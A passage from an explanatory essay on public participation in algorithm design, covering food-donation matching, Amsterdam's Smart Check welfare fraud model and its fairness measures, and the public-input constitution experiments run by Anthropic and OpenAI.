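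Participants also decided how much each group's votes should count, and gave the most weight to the nonprofit's staff. The algorithm produced a shortlist, and a human dispatcher made the final choice.

Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on past donations. Compared with the dispatchers, it sent more food to poorer areas with less access to groceries, without making the drives noticeably longer. This is encouraging, but it was a simulation, so it can't show whether volunteers would have accepted the same trips. The people who eat the food also had no vote as a separate group and depended on recipient organisations to represent them.

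*WeBuildAI* reports that the exercise also exposed inconsistencies in how the staff made decisions. Everyone involved wanted the food to reach somebody, which made compromise easier.

### Smart Check and the council that said no

Amsterdam's caseworkers check every application for welfare benefits and send suspicious ones to investigators. The investigators can request bank records, summon applicants to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, but they can delay payments that people badly need.

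In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, an algorithm to do the first screening. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people, find more of the real errors and save €2.4 million a year. They also had in mind a recent scandal in which the national government used an algorithm to profile parents and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 of them of childcare-benefit fraud. The cabinet resigned over it in 2021.

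Amsterdam shared its welfare fraud models with journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw*, and ran the journalists' tests on data it couldn't legally release. The journalists published the story, which also appears as the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* covers the statistics separately.

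In autumn 2021, city employees presented Smart Check to the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said members wanted to know, "is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" The council was still not persuaded after two more meetings.

In March 2022, the council advised the city to stop. It argued that processing so much personal data was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. According to openresearch.amsterdam, a city research platform, the council also considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of risk, and objected to the lack of transparency and democratic control.

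The developers removed age and other variables that could introduce bias, but continued with the project. This matches Arnstein's description of placation, in which people may advise but officials keep the right to decide. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the full council would never have supported it because its members were too emotional about the benefits system. But their objection to the amount of data was reasoned, and no improvement in the algorithm's accuracy would have fully answered it.

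### A fairness correction that didn't last

Smart Check scored each application on 15 features, including the applicant's assets and previous benefits, and flagged those that scored above 0.56. It was trained on about 3,400 past investigations. The model didn't use nationality or gender, but the features it did use could still be associated with them.

The city had to decide what would count as fair treatment. Lighthouse Reports gives four measures for the first model:

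| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants. The last suggests bias against Dutch applicants, because flags on them were more often wrong. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly between groups.

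That choice doesn't give innocent people equal chances of being flagged. The figures imply that about 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the others needed no investigation. The model would have passed the city's test if it had wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group. But among applicants who needed no investigation, it would have flagged 28% of the Dutch (15/53) and 37% of the others (15/40).

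When the city tested the model in May 2022, it was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The developers tried to correct this by reweighting the training data. Suppose 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western applicants in the data had needed investigation. They could count each of the 60 as 0.83 of a case and each of the other 40 non-Western applicants as 1.25 cases, then do the reverse for Western applicants. Both groups would appear to need investigation half the time, so the model would be less likely to treat features associated with nationality as warning signs.

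Reweighting almost eliminated the difference by nationality in the test data. But among applicants who needed no investigation, full-time parents were already more likely than others to be flagged, and reweighting widened that gap.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal treatment of migrants overall could still hide discrimination against migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes. The city nevertheless tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. The table shows which group was more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage:

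| | Caseworkers | First model | After reweighting | Pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Dutch | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Almost equal | Dutch |
| Gender | Women | Men, by 14% | Men | Women, by 22% |

The pilot had reversed the direction of the bias. The city couldn't tell whether this was a lasting fault, and having so few applications would have made that difficult. If 800 men and 800 women had applied and the model had wrongly flagged 80 of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would mean about 98 women wrongly flagged. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time.

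Lighthouse Reports and the city disagree about whether the model was otherwise an improvement. Lighthouse Reports found that it mostly increased the number of investigations and was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. The city says on its platform that Smart Check appeared to perform better than the old method and reduced false positives. The city had no direct comparison from the same months because the model had replaced the caseworkers' initial screening during the pilot.

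More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of applicants. This probably explains why the model flagged too many people. A higher threshold could have fixed that, but not necessarily the differences between groups.

### Who decided, and what happened to the council

Amsterdam's elected city council learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, said the council was "being informed" rather than asked to decide. In October 2023 the city's executive accepted an audit office's recommendation that it should itself make decisions about the fairness of algorithms, and discuss with the council how certain it should be that they weren't biased. The letter accepting the recommendation, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), was about the city's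 algorithms in general.

In November, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city couldn't be sure that Smart Check didn't discriminate. De Koning's team had wanted perhaps another 12 months to improve it. The city council endorsed the decision the following April. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

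If the Participation Council had held a veto, the project would have ended about 20 months earlier. But developing Smart Check also led the city to test its caseworkers for bias. Stopping the pilot sent applicants back to a process that the city's own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Van der Vliet said her group had always considered that process discriminatory. By mid-2025, the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias.

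About two weeks after the pilot ended, the executive proposed abolishing the Participation Council, and the city council agreed in January 2024. Gemeente Amsterdam's *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024) says that an evaluation had found the participation council system wasn't working properly. There is no evidence that the Participation Council's opposition to Smart Check was the reason.

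A year later, the city created a successor council with six to twelve members. Under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), the executive appoints the members and must expressly consider advice that arrives on time, but doesn't have to follow it. Former members of the old council can't join. The city presents this as a term limit that gives other people a turn, though it also excludes everyone who advised on Smart Check.

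### Anthropic's public constitution

Amsterdam could at least identify the people who applied for welfare. A chatbot may affect almost anyone, so AI companies have experimented with consulting samples of the public instead.

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly by having a model judge answers against a constitution, a set of written principles. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to find out what would happen if the public wrote the principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. They couldn't balance the sample by race because the survey company didn't track it, and they screened out people who had never heard of generative AI.

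Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and added their own. The researchers supplied the first 21, including one that the AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, offensive statements and requests that a constitution couldn't fulfil, which left 275.

Software sorted the voters into two opinion groups according to how they had voted. The researchers then ranked the statements by "group-aware consensus":

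$$\text{consensus} = P(\text{agree in group 1}) \times P(\text{agree in group 2})$$

Each $P$ is the estimated probability that a random member of that group agrees with a statement. Suppose group 1 is twice as large as group 2, and 95% of group 1 and 50% of group 2 agree. About 80% of all voters then support the statement, but its consensus score is only 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475. The effective cutoff was 0.723, so the statement would fail.

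This protects a substantial opinion group, but it does little for small communities. If an opinion group of 700 people included ten speakers of a dialect, and all ten opposed a rule that everyone else supported, agreement in the group would still be 98.6%. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which is essentially correct for a community that small.

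The researchers kept enough of the top statements to cover 95 distinct ideas, merged similar statements, and rewrote them as instructions. Roughly half the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

Anthropic then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. They performed almost equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability. But it was two to three percentage points worse at reflecting the opinions of each American political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give political opinions. People who ask a model to be impartial may well prefer one that declines, even if it reflects their own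 opinions less closely.

The experiment didn't directly measure whether the models followed their principles, and that question was still open when *C3AI* (2025) appeared. The experiment also left the model to settle conflicts between principles. A rule to be helpful and a rule to be cautious might both have wide support, but the result for a particular user would depend on which one the model put first.

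When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had drawn on this research to add a principle on respect for disability rights. In January 2026, it replaced its list of principles with a much longer constitution, which its staff wrote with comments from outside experts.

### OpenAI's collective alignment

OpenAI's Model Spec, its equivalent of a constitution, is a public document about how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their answers in their native language.

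Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree. They ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choices. OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, then compared the two rankings. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time on average. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

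Like a safety total, this average could hide a minority who disagreed much more often. OpenAI acknowledged that disagreements among participants could reveal cultural divides, but focused on shared preferences.

The company turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, proposed new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model then checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed, for instance, that people would want the chatbot to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent, a point the automated method had missed.

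OpenAI's staff then adopted some proposals for the next release of the Model Spec, deferred others and rejected some on grounds of principle or feasibility. Some proposals clarified the wording, while others would have changed a principle. The company said it was less likely to change its most basic rules. It didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

Some of this caution was reasonable. Participants considered each prompt in isolation, so they might favour an answer that wrote a persuasive political message without considering what would happen if somebody sent millions of them. But the company chose the prompts, interpreted the answers and made the final decision, which in Arnstein's terms is consultation. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in collective alignment, which it hopes will help "keep humanity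 in control" of how AI behaves.

### Who takes part, and on what terms

Both companies' samples left out people who might be especially exposed to a chatbot's errors. Anthropic screened out people unfamiliar with the technology after they caused problems in a trial run. This probably made the answers more useful, but in March 2023 only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. OpenAI required participants to read English, which excluded many people who depend on safeguards in other languages, where filters often work worse.

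Small communities can have little influence on a participatory process even when the sample is large. A random sample of 1,000 people would include about ten from a community that makes up 1% of the population, and ten people can't represent much of the disagreement within it. Researchers can deliberately recruit more people from small groups, but they first have to know which groups to look for. Even then, the other participants could outvote those groups if decisions were made by ordinary vote.

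Participation also takes work. In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Sloane and colleagues distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. They warn against "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses people's involvement to make a project look fairer than it is. They also argue that designers should recognise participation as work, which can easily be neglected. Members of Amsterdam's new advisory council, for example, receive an expense allowance capped at the tax-free limit for volunteers, while the city paid Deloitte €35,000 for its advice on Smart Check.

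People may reasonably stop volunteering if their input has no effect. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that repeated consultation without tangible results can cause "participation fatigue". The Participation Council got some variables removed, but it stopped engaging with the developers after six months because it had objected to the project itself.

By the time the council saw Smart Check, the city had been working on it for about two years. Late consultation tends to limit people to commenting on details, because officials have already chosen the problem and spent money on a solution. De Zwart suggested a different project, an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but hadn't applied. If the city had asked benefit recipients in 2019 what they needed, it might have started with that project.

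In *Designing for Proactive Accountability*, Katzman, Green and Dillahunt (2026) similarly argue that technology governance often leaves marginalised communities with little power to deal with harms until after they occur. They look for ways to act sooner in Detroit's food sovereignty movement, in which residents seek control over their own food supply.

The developers of Smart Check knew it would affect welfare applicants, but nobody can list every community that a general-purpose language model will affect. In *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024), Suresh and colleagues argue that affected communities can't meaningfully shape a model intended for every purpose. They recommend involving people in narrower settings, such as clinical care or journalism, where participants can discuss specific harms and set shared rules for several applications. For example, patients could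 help decide how a hospital's chatbot handles questions about medicines without writing rules for the whole model.

The companies that train the models would still need public input. If the underlying model works poorly in a language, patients who speak it can refuse to use the hospital's chatbot, but they can't improve the model.

### Why involve people anyway?

Most of these problems are reasons to improve participation, and excluding people would usually make them worse. Affected people often notice things that developers miss. The patient group correctly warned about the liver score's five-year cap three years before the scheme began, and Amsterdam's council identified variables that the developers then agreed to remove. Meg Young argues in *Participatory AI Begin with the Most Affected People* that communities can also direct developers towards problems people actually have.

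Even when participation doesn't improve a design, it can let people hear and challenge the reasons for a decision. That matters most when a lower total depends on exposing one group to more risk, because developers owe that group a reason beyond the total itself. A developer who consults the group but never answers its objections hasn't given that reason. Requiring developers to respond publicly and in writing to every serious objection would take little effort and would make it harder to collect opinions just for show.

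Some groups have gone further by keeping control of what developers need. Birhane and colleagues discuss Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that collected recordings from its community to build speech-recognition tools for the Māori language. The recordings gave it bargaining power, which the Norwegian metalworkers also had, and it refused to hand them over to large technology companies.

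Few affected groups are in that position, so their power to refuse would usually have to come from law or from the organisation that runs the system. A veto is easiest to justify when the group bears most of the risk and people can manage without the new system. Smart Check largely met those conditions, since the applicants faced the investigations and the city could keep using caseworkers. A veto over a hazardous-waste site is harder to justify because the waste still has to go somewhere.
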